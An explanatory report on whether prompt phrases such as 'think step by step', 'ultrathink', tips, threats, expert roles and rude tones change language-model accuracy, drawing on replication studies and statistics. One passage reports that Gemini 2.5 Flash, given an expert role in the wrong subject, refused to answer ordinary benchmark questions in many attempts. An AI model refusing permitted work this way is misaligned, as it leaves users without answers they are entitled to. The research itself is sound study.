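Claude Code is a clear example. In *Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison quoted Anthropic's April 2025 guide, which listed the phrases "think", "think hard", "think harder" and "ultrathink" as each giving the model a larger allowance of reasoning tokens. The unofficial site Decode Claude put the allowance for "ultrathink" at 31,999 tokens. In January 2026 Anthropic dropped the keyword and turned reasoning on by default.

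It brought the word back two months later, when "ultrathink" began setting the next turn to high effort, according to the release notes in NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.68*. Effort is Anthropic's scale for how much a model reasons and how thoroughly it works. Claude Fast's *Ultracode in Claude Code*, a commercial blog post, dates the latest change to 26 October 2026. Since then, typing "ultrathink" in the tool's terminal can raise a single turn to the second-highest of five effort levels on several recent models.

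Many guides written in 2025 recommend the other phrases for this effect, which they no longer have. Anthropic explains that Claude Code now treats "think", "think hard" and "think more" as ordinary text.

ChatGPT went through a similar change. With GPT-5, OpenAI introduced a router that sent each request to either a fast model or a reasoning model. The router read the prompt, so a request to think hard could in principle affect which model answered. Gizmodo reported in *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* that OpenAI ended automatic switching to reasoning in December 2025 for free users and subscribers to its cheap Go plan. Their requests then went to the fast GPT-5.2 Instant by default.

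Paying users kept some automatic switching for longer. iGeeksBlog's *ChatGPT gets a GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning slider as Luna expands free chats* describes a slider, introduced in August 2026, that let them set the amount of reasoning. At that point ChatGPT could still move a request from the lowest setting, Instant, to the next one up.

By mid-October 2026 it no longer did so on the Plus and Pro plans, according to OpenAI's help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*. OpenAI also wrote there that asking ChatGPT to "think harder" or "think deeply" would not change the level. By the end of the month it had removed that sentence, though the page still directed users to the slider. ChatGPT Business accounts can differ because they have a setting that adds reasoning automatically while Instant is selected.

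Asking a model to think harder may still lengthen its reply, even if no setting is changed. The reasoning models in Meincke and colleagues' study took 20% to 80% longer with "Think step by step" than with the direct prompt, although some of that time may have gone into a visible explanation rather than extra reasoning.

More reasoning doesn't necessarily make a model much more accurate. In four commercial models that already had reasoning on, Preet and colleagues raised the limit on reasoning from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens per question. Accuracy rose by 0.48 to 2.10 points. The models used only 7% to 20% of the larger limit on average, so most questions did not need it. Claude Sonnet 4 scored the same with the 1,024-token limit as with no reasoning, despite using 406 reasoning tokens per question.

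Results on multiple-choice questions may understate how much extra effort helps on long tasks. Anthropic found in programming tests that its models tried more unusual cases and checked more of their work at higher effort levels. It also warns that they are prone to overthinking at the highest level. For most users of these products, the effort setting is now a more reliable way than a prompt phrase to get more reasoning.

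### The direct answers in these experiments

The main objection to this case is that some of the direct answers may have included reasoning. Meincke and colleagues and Preet and colleagues asked models to answer directly, but a model asked for only a letter can still write a few lines of working first. If the models reasoned in both conditions, the phrase would look less useful than it is, and the small gains would show that models reason without the phrase, not that they would do equally well without reasoning. People who hold that the phrase is no longer needed can accept this, because leaving out the phrase does not stop the model from reasoning.

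## The case that the reported gains do not replicate

If newer models do as well without the phrase as with it, their training may have made it unnecessary, or prompt phrases may never have helped as much as the early papers reported. People who hold the second view argue that published gains depend on the questions, models and scoring methods that the researchers chose. Their main evidence is *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff, 2024). The title refers to the replication crisis in psychology, where other researchers repeated many well-known experiments and did not get the same results.

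### Five findings tested again

Vaugrante and colleagues tested six models in June 2024: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, and the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3. They chose 150 questions by hand from each of five sources: CommonsenseQA, StrategyQA, NumGLUE (arithmetic), ScienceQA (school science) and a set of cognitive reflection tests, which are short puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. They left out questions with errors or ambiguities and set the temperature to 0.

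The researchers compared each technique with the plain question. Every prompt included an instruction to write the final answer after four hash signs so that a program could find it.

| Technique | What it adds to the question | Average change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step phrase | "Let's think step by step" | 0 |
| ExpertPrompting | A description of the model as an expert | 1 |
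| EmotionPrompting | An emotional phrase, such as "This is very important to my career" | 1 |
| Sandbagging | A biography of a very educated or very uneducated user | −1 for either biography |
| Re-Reading | The question a second time | Significant gain in the two Llama 3 models only |

The largest gain from the step-by-step phrase was 8.67 points, by Llama 3 70B on CommonsenseQA. The same model lost 11.33 points on StrategyQA, the largest change in either direction. That loss was statistically significant by itself, but the experiment tested 30 model-benchmark pairs, and chance alone would make one or two of them look significant. On NumGLUE, the six models together gained 2.78 points, but the test statistic for that result is consistent with anything from a loss of about 1 point to a gain of about 7.

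Two of the five benchmarks that Vaugrante and colleagues used were unlikely to show a gain. Kojima and colleagues had found that "think step by step" lowered accuracy on CommonsenseQA, and their gain on StrategyQA disappeared when they changed the ending of the prompt. Their large, stable gains came from GSM8K and MultiArith, which Vaugrante and colleagues did not use.

The two ExpertPrompting results also measure different things. The later test measured accuracy, while the original paper used a language model to judge the quality of whole replies and reported that the expert version was better 48.5% of the time. A reply can be clearer or more detailed without being more accurate, so both results could be right.

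Sandbagging is a supposed weakness of models: in an earlier experiment, they seemed to give worse answers to users who described themselves as uneducated. Vaugrante and colleagues found that models scored 0.1 points higher with the uneducated user's biography than with the educated user's.

Re-Reading, which repeats the question in the prompt, could plausibly help because a model processes text from left to right and can read the second copy with the complete question already in view. The researchers who proposed the technique reported average gains of 2.5 to 2.9 points, including on GPT-3.5. In the replication, only the Llama 3 models improved significantly, and the largest gain among the other four models was 2 points, for Claude 3 Opus. Preet and colleagues later found that repeating the question several times slightly lowered accuracy in a group of models that included Llama.

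*Prompt Engineering Techniques for Language Model Reasoning Lack Replicability* (Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff, 2025), published in a machine-learning journal, extends their earlier study. They added two older models, Vicuna and BLOOM, and a technique called Rephrase-and-Respond, in which the model restates the question before answering it. They again found almost no significant differences. BLOOM dates from 2022, so newer training can't explain all of these results, although Kojima and colleagues had already reported that "think step by step" did not help small models.

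### How a gain of 115% became 2.58%

Cheng Li and colleagues introduced EmotionPrompting in 2023 and claimed a relative improvement of 115%. They had tested 11 emotional phrases, and Vaugrante and colleagues found that the claim was based on the best-performing phrase instead of the average. Using the original paper's numbers, Vaugrante and colleagues recalculated the average improvement over all 11 phrases as 4.42% on tasks from BIG-Bench and 2.58% over all benchmarks. A relative improvement of 2.58% would raise a model's accuracy from 60% to about 61.5%.

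Picking the best of several phrases produces an apparent gain even when none of them works. Suppose a researcher tries 11 useless phrases, each on a different set of 150 questions, with a model that gets 80% right. By luck, the highest score will typically be about 5 percentage points above 80%. On a hard task, a lucky rise from 2% to 6% becomes a 200% improvement when reported as a relative increase.

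In their own test, Vaugrante and colleagues gave each question a randomly chosen phrase from the original list. They left out "Are you sure?" because models tended to reply to it and ignore the question. The average gain was 1 point, well within the range of chance.

### How many questions a test needs

A test with too few questions can miss a real gain. The probability that a test will detect a real difference of a given size is its statistical power, and researchers usually aim for 80%. If the two conditions use different questions, each needs approximately this many:

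n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the accuracy without the phrase and p₂ the accuracy with it, both as fractions. The number 7.85 is approximately (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm and 0.84 to 80% power.

For accuracies of 80% and 84%, the part in square brackets is 0.16 + 0.1344 = 0.2944. Multiplying by 7.85 gives 2.31, and dividing that by 0.04² gives about 1,440 questions per condition. A test needs about 6,000 questions per condition to tell 80% from 82%.

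With 150 questions per condition, the test has an 80% chance of detecting a phrase that raises accuracy from 80% to about 91% or lowers it to about 66%. It would detect a rise to 84% only about 15% of the time. This explains why a gain of 8.67 points for Llama 3 70B was not statistically significant.

A test needs fewer questions if the model answers the same ones with and without the phrase, because it then compares each question with itself. Cai, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, used this method in a study of polite and rude prompts. They calculated the 95% confidence interval as

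average difference ± t × s ÷ √N

where N is the number of questions, t is close to 2 for large samples, and s is the standard deviation of the differences on individual questions. If most answers stay the same, s is small and the interval is narrow.

Suppose that in every 100 questions the phrase corrects seven wrong answers and makes three right answers wrong. The gain is still 4 points, but only 10 answers change. Then s² is 0.10 − 0.04², or about 0.098, and the test needs 7.85 × 0.098 ÷ 0.04², or about 480, questions. If the phrase changed more answers in both directions for the same gain, the test would need more questions.

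Vaugrante and colleagues also asked each model the same questions with and without the phrase. But their published test statistics match a calculation that treats the two sets of questions as unrelated, which loses this advantage. In the example above, even a paired test with 150 questions would reliably detect only gains of about 7 points or more.

The overall average is much more precise because it combines 4,500 answers per condition. If the models answered about 80% correctly, the margin of error is about 2 percentage points. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a large average gain on these questions, but weak evidence about any one model on any one benchmark.

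Small tests also exaggerate the gains they do detect. With 150 questions per condition, a difference has to be about 9 points to be significant. If a phrase really adds 4 points, a study of that size can find a significant gain only if luck more than doubles it. A later study with more questions will find a smaller gain, even if nobody made a mistake.

### Questions, scoring and models that change

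Faulty benchmark questions can hide a gain, since a model that reasons its way to the right answer scores nothing if the answer key is wrong. Vaugrante and colleagues found that 10.9% of the questions in CommonsenseQA had punctuation errors that simple code could detect, and that many questions in the benchmarks they examined were nonsensical, incomplete or wrong. Checking questions by hand solves this problem, but it takes so long that the researchers ended up with only 150 per benchmark.

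Scoring is hard because models rarely reply with the answer alone. Vaugrante and colleagues tried several methods from earlier papers and found errors in many of them. Simple pattern-matching rules were often too vague. A score based on overlapping words marked correct replies as wrong because they were much longer than the answer in the key, which is a particular problem when testing a phrase that makes replies longer. When a language model did the marking, the question influenced its marks. They finally used matching rules, then GPT-4o for replies the rules could not classify, and checked the results by hand.

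The layout and wording of a prompt can matter more than the technique under test. *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Dobariya, 2026) cites a finding by Sclar and colleagues that minor changes in layout and wording altered accuracy by up to 76 points on some benchmarks. Two teams can therefore test the same phrase and get different results because one of them put the answer options on separate lines. Testing several layouts and reporting the range of scores would reduce this problem, but it takes several times as many model runs. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Inference-Time Methods for Improving LLM Reliability* (2025), a survey of techniques for getting more reliable answers from an unchanged model, found that studies use a wide variety of benchmarks and models, which also makes their results hard to compare.

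Finally, companies update and withdraw their models. OpenAI retired text-davinci-002, the model in Kojima and colleagues' main experiment, in January 2024, five months before Vaugrante and colleagues began their tests. GPT-4o, which much of the later research tested, is no longer available to most users, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Being mean to ChatGPT can boost its accuracy* (Fortune, November 2026). In *Proprietary LLMs impede scientific transparency and reproducibility* (2026), McLoughlin, Palmer and colleagues recommend that psychology researchers give priority to open models, which anyone can download and keep.

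### Tips, threats and expert roles

Some users offer the model a tip, threaten it or tell it that it is an expert. Wharton Generative AI Labs tested these methods in its Prompting Science Reports by asking each question many times. According to the group's *Research and Insights*, the third report found that neither tips nor threats significantly improved results on difficult benchmarks. Results on individual questions sometimes changed a lot, but the researchers could not predict which questions would benefit.

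The fourth report, *Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), tested prompts that assign the model a role. The roles included a world-class expert in physics and other subjects, a layperson, a young child, and a four-year-old who thinks the moon is made of cheese. The questions were the 198 in GPQA Diamond and 300 on engineering, law and chemistry from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. The researchers asked each of six models every question 25 times.

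No expert role reliably improved accuracy on GPQA Diamond, even when the expert's subject matched the question. The only significant gain there came from the young child role, which raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy by 9.8 points. One such result among several dozen comparisons could easily be chance. On MMLU-Pro, expert roles gave no significant gain in five of the six models. The sixth, Gemini 2.0 Flash, improved with all five expert roles, by 8.9 points with the engineer role. Five gains in one model are harder to attribute to chance, but its successor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did not improve with any of those roles.

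The toddler role lowered accuracy in four of the six models, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine. When Gemini 2.5 Flash was assigned the role of an expert in the wrong subject, it refused to answer in an average of 10.56 of the 25 attempts per question, usually on the grounds that it lacked the relevant expertise.

Asking each question 25 times reduces the noise from a model's random choice of tokens, but it doesn't add questions, so small gains on GPQA Diamond remain hard to detect.

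### Rude prompts

The best-known study of rudeness, *Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2025), used far fewer questions. The researchers had ChatGPT write 50 multiple-choice questions and put each to GPT-4o in five tones, with ten runs per tone. Accuracy rose steadily with rudeness, from 80.8% with openings such as "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?" to 84.8% with openings such as "Hey gofer, figure this out."

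A difference of 4 points on 50 questions is two questions. The researchers reported very small p-values because they compared the ten runs with one another. That comparison shows whether GPT-4o would repeat the difference on the same 50 questions, but not whether it would do so on others.

In a second paper, *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2026) reran the same questions in February 2026 and got a different result. GPT-4o scored 82.2% with very polite prompts, 80.4% with neutral ones and 82.6% with very rude ones, so the earlier steady rise had disappeared. In the same test, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scored 92% with very rude prompts and 84% with neutral ones, but on a larger set of 570 MMLU questions it did significantly worse with very rude prompts than with neutral ones, by 3.9 points.

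On the larger set, the researchers tried seven tones on four models, again with ten runs each. No tone beat the neutral prompt by more than about 2 points, but threats lowered GPT-5-nano's accuracy by 11 points and flattery lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's by 10. Wording can therefore have a large effect on a model's accuracy without giving users a reliable way to improve it.

Cai and colleagues tested a larger set of 1,446 questions from six MMLU subjects on GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout. They used three tones, taking the polite and rude openings from Dobariya and Kumar's first study, and ran each prompt ten times. Only 4 of their 54 comparisons within a subject were significant, and about 3 would be expected by chance. When they combined the subjects into sciences and humanities, the largest difference was 1.94 points, in favour of neutral prompts over very rude ones.

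### Null results when the models reason anyway

Defenders of the step-by-step phrase reply that a null result is weak evidence if the models were free to reason in both conditions. Vaugrante and colleagues asked for the final answer after a marker, so a model could work through the problem first with or without the phrase. GPT-4o's replies averaged 531 characters without the phrase and 931 with it, and its accuracy was practically the same. Since 531 characters, or about 90 words, is enough for several steps of reasoning, the experiment may have compared shorter reasoning with longer reasoning.

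Vaugrante and colleagues largely accept this. They suspect that developers have trained newer models to reason by default, and they think the phrase could well have helped models of GPT-3's generation. They counter that GPT-3.5 often answered briefly without the phrase, yet adding it did not improve accuracy significantly. However, GPT-3.5 benefited more than GPT-4o, and with 750 questions, an unpaired test on a single model would reliably detect only gains of about 5 points or more.

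The null result still matters to someone who simply types a question, because that person also leaves the model free to reason.

The two 2026 studies of tone suggest how much the reasoning itself can matter. In the first, Dobariya and Kumar apparently asked the models for only the letter of the answer. In the second, Kumar and Dobariya asked the same four models the same 570 MMLU questions but told them, in every tone, to show their reasoning step by step.

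| Model | Accuracy across seven tones, letter only | Accuracy across seven tones, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79.3% to 81.3% | 87.8% to 89.0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 71.2% to 82.4% | 86.2% to 87.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.4% to 90.7% | 87.7% to 90.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 60.5% to 73.0% | 85.3% to 88.3% |

With reasoning, GPT-4o scored about 8 points higher and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite at least 12 points higher, and the prompt's tone mattered much less for GPT-5-nano and Flash Lite. Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed. The wording of the tones and some model settings also changed between the two studies, so the reasoning instruction may not explain all of the improvement. But a test that lets models reason in both conditions could not detect this kind of gain.

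## How the size of the gain depends on the comparison

The gain from a step-by-step phrase is the difference between a model's scores with and without it, so it depends on how the model answers without the phrase as much as on the phrase itself. Without the phrase, Kojima and colleagues started the answer for the model, while Vaugrante and colleagues let the model write as much as it liked before its final answer. Ariel and colleagues measured how much this choice matters by testing the same models on the same questions both ways.

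### Two ways to get a direct answer

In a requested direct answer, the researcher asks for the answer alone, but the model may still write out its working. In a forced direct answer, the researcher keeps the model from writing out its working by beginning the answer for it and soon cutting it off.

Ariel and colleagues illustrate the difference with a MATH-500 question about someone who wants to divide 10 by 2/3 and needs to know what to multiply 10 by. The correct answer is 3/2. They put the question to Qwen3-30B, an Alibaba model, in three ways:

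- With "Let's think step by step", it wrote 218 tokens and answered 3/2.
- When the prompt asked for only the final answer, without any working, it still explained that dividing by a fraction means multiplying by its reciprocal. It wrote 84 tokens and answered 3/2.
- When the researchers opened the answer box for it, it wrote "10 × 3/2" in 12 tokens, which was wrong.

On this question, the phrase gains nothing over the requested answer but turns the wrong forced answer into a right one.

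The researchers repeated this comparison on 29 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with up to 35 billion parameters. They also tested six more models, the largest with 675 billion parameters, and Qwen4-Max, Alibaba's commercial flagship, with its reasoning mode off. They limited forced answers to 16 tokens. Because a prompt's layout and wording affect accuracy, they used 24 randomly drawn prompt templates for each condition and averaged each model's gain over them.

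The questions came from GSM8K, MATH-500, BIG-Bench Hard and HotpotQA. Each HotpotQA question comes with ten Wikipedia passages and requires combining facts from them. The researchers ran HotpotQA last, to check whether their findings held on a benchmark they had not used in the analysis. They allowed 64 tokens for its forced answers because some correct answers are long names.

### Models that reason when asked not to

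Ariel and colleagues call a requested answer long if it exceeds 16 tokens, the limit for forced answers. A model's *w* is the share of its requested answers that are long. Across the 29 models, *w* averaged 43% on both GSM8K and MATH-500 and 32% on BIG-Bench Hard. On GSM8K, some models never gave a long answer and others always did.

A long answer doesn't always contain reasoning. The researchers had another language model read about 2,500 requested answers and check whether each contained a step that the question did not already state. It found such a step in 68% of the long answers on MATH-500, 63% on GSM8K and 44% on BIG-Bench Hard. Most of the other long answers only added text, such as a restatement of the question. Short answers almost never contained reasoning, so *w* is an upper limit on how often a model reasons when asked not to.

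The wording of the request matters a great deal. On GSM8K, every answer was long when the prompt gave no instruction about working, and a third were still long when it said "Do not show any working under any circumstances". Requested accuracy rose and fell with *w* in every model whose *w* changed substantially between wordings, which was 13 models on GSM8K and 15 on MATH-500. Average forced accuracy on GSM8K stayed between 22.8% and 25.1% under all the wordings.

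Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, found the same behaviour in a separate test of six models with reasoning switched off or set to its minimum. On GSM8K and MATH, 99.7% of replies contained a reasoning step. Telling the models to answer without reasoning reduced the share to 62%. The same instruction reduced it from 46% to 5% on multiple-choice questions and from 5% to almost zero on yes-or-no questions.

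The format of a question also affects how often a model reasons. Lei and colleagues wrote the same set of numerical questions in three formats and gave them to Qwen3-32B with its reasoning mode off. The model reasoned in 37% of replies when it only had to confirm or reject a proposed answer, 87% when it had options to choose from, and 90% when it had to produce the answer itself. Producing an answer probably takes more intermediate steps than checking one.

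Training may be part of the cause. Developers train some models to switch between reasoning and answering directly, but according to *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025), these models often reason even in direct mode. A different training recipe reduced this reasoning, nearly halving the length of direct replies on MATH-500 without lowering accuracy.

### How reasoning in the direct answer shrinks the gain

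Qwen4-Max was the most accurate of the 36 models on both mathematics benchmarks, and it reasoned in most of its requested answers. The table shows its results on 100 questions per benchmark. The gains are calculated from unrounded scores.

| Benchmark | Accuracy with the phrase | Requested accuracy | Forced accuracy | Gain over requested (points) | Gain over forced (points) | *w* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
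| GSM8K | 96.3% | 94.9% | 90.2% | 1.4 | 6.1 | 76% |
| MATH-500 | 98.9% | 95.5% | 83.9% | 3.3 | 15.0 | 76% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 92.0% | 84.0% | 75.9% | 8.0 | 16.2 | 39% |
| HotpotQA | 66.0% | 63.5% | 63.9% | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1% |

In a larger run on 398 MATH-500 questions, the phrase raised Qwen4-Max's score by 2.7 points compared with its requested answers (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 3.9) and by 16.0 points compared with its forced answers (12.5 to 19.5).

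Simple arithmetic accounts for most of this difference. Let C be a model's accuracy with the phrase and F its forced accuracy. Suppose that its long requested answers are as accurate as its answers with the phrase, and its short ones as accurate as its forced answers. Then:

requested accuracy = *w* × C + (1 − *w*) × F

Subtracting this from C gives the gain over requested answers:

gain over requested = (1 − *w*) × (C − F) = (1 − *w*) × gain over forced

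In the larger run, 79% of Qwen4-Max's requested answers were long. The formula therefore predicts a gain of 0.21 × 16.0 = 3.4 points, which is close to the measured 2.7 and within its confidence interval. The model was already getting about four-fifths of the benefit of written reasoning without being asked to think step by step.

The two assumptions are only roughly true. On MATH-500, the 29 open-weight models got 38.0% of questions right when their requested answers were long. On the same questions, they scored 46.9% with the phrase and 17.7% when forced. Many of the long requested answers contained no reasoning, which partly explains why they were less accurate than answers with the phrase.

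### Which models appear to gain most

Models differ in *w*, so the choice between forced and requested direct answers as the baseline can change which of two models seems to benefit more. Suppose models A and B both score 30% when forced to answer directly, and with the phrase A scores 70% and B scores 90%. Measured against forced answers, A gains 40 points and B gains 60. But suppose that when asked for the answer alone, A never reasons and B still reasons on three-quarters of the questions. A then scores 30% and B scores 75%, so measured against requested answers, A gains 40 points and B gains 15.

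Ariel and colleagues checked every pair of the 29 models for reversals like this. Switching from requested to forced answers reversed 18% of pairs on BIG-Bench Hard, 20% on GSM8K and 21% on MATH-500. Changing only the prompt template reversed 4% to 8%. Some of the reversals involved models with nearly equal gains, but on MATH-500, 50 of the 314 pairs whose gains differed by more than 5 points under both comparisons also changed order.

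The choice of comparison affects the claim that newer, stronger models gain less from the phrase. On MATH-500, a model with 10 points more forced accuracy gained about 11 points more over its forced answers, but a model with 10 points more requested accuracy gained only 0.3 points more over its requested answers. Stronger models in this study benefited more from reasoning in writing, but they did more of it unasked, so requesting it added little. Meincke and colleagues conclude that the phrase helps older or smaller models most. Because they base this on requested answers and free replies, it can hold for the phrase without holding for reasoning itself.

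Other prompting techniques have the same problem. On GSM8K, Ariel and colleagues put five example questions in the prompt with only their final answers. This lowered requested accuracy by 5.67 points but raised forced accuracy by 2.87. The examples led the models to reply with just a number, and *w* fell from 43.7% to 4.0%. Judged by requested accuracy alone, the examples look harmful, but much of the harm probably came from stopping the models' unprompted reasoning.

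### What the four main studies compared

Ariel and colleagues also classified published claims about which models benefit from a prompting technique. Of 20 comparisons with a direct answer, only four constrained that answer. In the other 16, the model was free to reason first. Their list includes three of the four main studies described above. It omits the study by Vaugrante and colleagues, but that study's published prompt shows which group it belongs to.

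| Study | What the phrase was compared with | Could the model reason first? | Gain from the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kojima and colleagues | An answer that the researchers began | Hardly | 30.3 points on GSM8K |
| Meincke and colleagues, direct prompt | A request for the answer without explanation or thinking | Yes, against instructions | 4.4 to 13.5 points in non-reasoning models |
| Preet and colleagues | A request for the letter of the answer | Yes, against instructions | 4.4 points on average without built-in reasoning |
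| Meincke and colleagues, default prompt | The question alone | Yes | Little for most models |
| Vaugrante and colleagues | The question, with the final answer after a marker | Yes | 0 points on average |

Kojima and colleagues used a comparison that was close to a forced answer. Their model could write up to 128 tokens after "The answer (arabic numerals) is", but the scoring program took the first number it found as the answer. If the model had started with "4 × 2 = 8", its answer would have been scored as 4, so reasoning at that point could only have lowered its score.

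Vaugrante and colleagues deliberately did the opposite, so in their condition without the phrase, models could reply freely instead of having to answer directly. If *w* is close to 100%, the formula predicts almost no gain, however much reasoning helps.

The clearest case comes from Meincke and colleagues, who made both comparisons with the same models and questions. Differences in models or benchmarks therefore cannot explain why the phrase helped much more in one comparison than in the other.

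Preet and colleagues probably understate the gain slightly. They allowed 4,096 tokens for a reply that needed only a letter, so some models may have reasoned before answering.

Reasoning in the reply might also explain why switching on built-in reasoning helped GPT-5.4 far more than Claude Sonnet 4. Preet and colleagues suggest that some models already do much of their reasoning in the reply when answering directly. Lei and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 usually gave only a bare answer to multiple-choice questions, even when the prompt said "Think step by step". If it did the same in Preet and colleagues' study, its direct answers contained little reasoning, so built-in reasoning had more to add. Lei and colleagues' finding also means that a user who turns off built-in reasoning in GPT-5.4 may not be able to make the model reason by adding the phrase.

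Lei and colleagues' experiment gives an idea of how much the comparison alone can change a result. They asked three Qwen3 models and DeepSeek-V4-Flash the same questions, all with built-in reasoning off, and changed only how they obtained the answer.

| Questions | Free to write | Told not to reason | Answer begun for the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 83.9% | 83.9% | 74.7% |
| Multiple choice | 77.7% | 72.7% | 59.9% |
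| Open-ended mathematics | 83.8% | 71.6% | 32.8% |

Whatever these models would score in mathematics with a step-by-step phrase, the reported gain would be 12 points larger against the prompt that forbids reasoning than against free replies, and 51 points larger against answers whose opening words the researchers wrote. That 51-point range is more than enough to cover the disagreement between a gain of 30 points and a gain of zero.

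The comparison does not explain all of the disagreement between studies. Kojima and colleagues found their largest stable gains on arithmetic problems, while most of the later studies used multiple-choice questions about science and general knowledge, where written reasoning may help less. Unprompted reasoning also cannot fully account for the null result that Vaugrante and colleagues report for GPT-3.5, because the model often answered briefly without the phrase. Working out how much of the disagreement comes from the comparison would require *w* for every model in every study.

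### Problems with forced answers and with the correction

Forcing an answer removes written reasoning, but it can also lower measured accuracy in other ways. In the table above, the models were equally accurate on yes-or-no questions whether or not the prompt forbade reasoning, and they almost never reasoned when told not to. Their accuracy fell by 9 points when the researchers began the answer for them, so lost reasoning can't be the main cause of that drop. Some models left the first box empty or unclosed, or corrected themselves afterwards, and Lei and colleagues scored only that box.

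Forcing an answer can also make a model more accurate. Ariel and colleagues found that Qwen3.6-35B scored 36.2% on MATH-500 when asked for the answer and 50.7% when they wrote the start of its reply. The two scores should have been about equal, because the model wrote long answers to only 4% of the questions when asked. The gap was smaller for most models. On questions that the typical model answered briefly when asked, its accuracy was 0.1 points lower with asking than with forcing on MATH-500 and 3.4 points lower on GSM8K.

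The correction, which multiplies a model's gain over forced answers by 1 − *w*, cut the number of pairs in the wrong order from 84 to 24 out of 406 on MATH-500, and from 83 to 48 on GSM8K. On BIG-Bench Hard, it helped only when the scoring accepted correct answers in the wrong format.

The correction failed on HotpotQA, where the two comparisons ordered 84 of 406 pairs of models differently before it and 88 after it. Long answers were often just long names, and only 20% contained reasoning, so *w* was a poor measure of reasoning. The phrase also improved accuracy very little on this benchmark, and small differences between the direct answers were enough to change the order of the models.

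These tests covered only English questions with a final answer in a box. Ariel and colleagues tested only one commercial model, Qwen4-Max, so the size of the effect in other companies' flagship models remains uncertain.

### Which comparison to use

For someone who types a question into a chatbot, the relevant comparison is with a free reply. Meincke and colleagues and Vaugrante and colleagues found little gain over that baseline.

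The size of the gain changes if the prompt asks for a short reply. An instruction such as "Just give me the number" can make a model's calculations less accurate, and removing it may help as much as adding a phrase such as "think step by step".

Companies often need a bare answer because another program has to read it. For them, the right comparison is a direct answer requested in the exact wording they plan to use, because rewording the request changes how often the model reasons. The wrong comparison can lead a team to use chain-of-thought prompting on the wrong models. Ariel and colleagues simulated a team that could use it on only a third of its models and requested direct answers from the rest. On MATH-500, when the team picked that third by gains over forced answers, the chosen models gained an average of 13 points less than when it picked by gains over requested answers. Multiplying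 each gain over forced answers by 1 − *w* removed most of this loss. On the mathematics benchmarks, about 50 replies per model were enough to estimate *w*, which requires only the lengths of the replies and not the correct answers.

Measuring what written reasoning contributes requires a comparison with forced answers, preferably alongside requested ones in case forcing disturbs a model. The forced comparison is also more stable. On GSM8K, rewording the request for a final answer reversed the order of 13% of model pairs when models were compared by their gains over requested answers, and 1% when they were compared by their gains over forced answers.

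## Which tasks gain and which lose

Written reasoning may help with only some kinds of question, which could explain why studies found large gains on arithmetic in 2022 and small ones later on science and general knowledge. *To CoT or Not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest test of this idea and combines a survey of published results with new experiments.

### Gains by type of task

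Sprague and colleagues searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared chain-of-thought prompting with direct answers. They sorted the 1,218 comparisons in those papers by task and averaged the gains for each. The mathematics and river questions below are adapted from GSM8K and CommonsenseQA, and the other two are illustrations.

| Kind of task | Average gain (points) | Example | Steps to the answer |
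|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic (following exact rules) | 14.2 | A coin shows heads. Ann flips it, Bob leaves it, Cara flips it and Dan flips it. Does it show heads? | Tails, tails, heads, tails. No. |
| Mathematics | 12.3 | Courtney counted 48 people, which was 20% too many. How many were there? | 48 is 120% of the true number, and 48 ÷ 1.2 = 40. |
| Logic | 6.9 | Every red box is locked. No locked box is empty. Box 4 is red. Is it empty? | It is red, so it is locked, so it is not empty. |
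| Everything else | 0.7 | It is a sunny day. At what point along a river would an upright cup fill with water? | A waterfall. There is nothing to calculate. |

In the first three groups, average accuracy was 45.5% with direct answers and 56.9% with a chain of thought. In the remaining tasks it was 56.1% and 56.8%. Sprague and colleagues do not count this 0.7-point gain as a success for written reasoning, because it uses much more computing. Combining several direct answers might have done as well with the same amount of computing.

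Some tasks outside the first three groups also gained a lot, but most of them contained hidden calculation or logic. For example, a BIG-Bench Hard task about following directions requires the model to count steps. In one part of MMLU, the model must judge two separate situations and choose the option that has both judgments right, so it has to keep track of two results. A few gains, such as one on rating the quality of dialogues, had no such explanation.

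A survey of published papers has the same weak comparisons as the papers themselves, and the same bias toward reporting successes. The new experiments avoid some of these problems because the researchers gave 14 models the same 20 sets of questions and checked that the direct answers came early in the reply. The largest gains for any model were 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on MATH. On everyday knowledge, language understanding and reading comprehension, models scored about the same with both kinds of prompt.

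The researchers also tested for significant gains in 182 pairings of a model with a set of questions on knowledge, common sense or everyday reasoning. They found them in 59 pairings, including 26 on MMLU or MMLU-Pro and 10 on StrategyQA. So it is not quite true, even for these models, that only calculation tasks gain.

### The equals sign on MMLU

MMLU includes subjects that often need formulas, such as physics, and subjects that rarely do, such as history. Sprague and colleagues divided its questions by whether the question or the model's reply contained an equals sign. Questions with an equals sign in either place accounted for as much as 95% of the gain from chain of thought on MMLU. On the other questions, direct answers were almost as accurate as answers that used a chain of thought.

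An equals sign is a crude indicator of mathematics, and it can come from the reply, so the division partly reflects what the model wrote. Users also can't use it to predict exactly which questions will gain. But most people can tell whether their question needs a calculation, and the finding suggests that this is a good guide.

### Planning a solution and carrying it out

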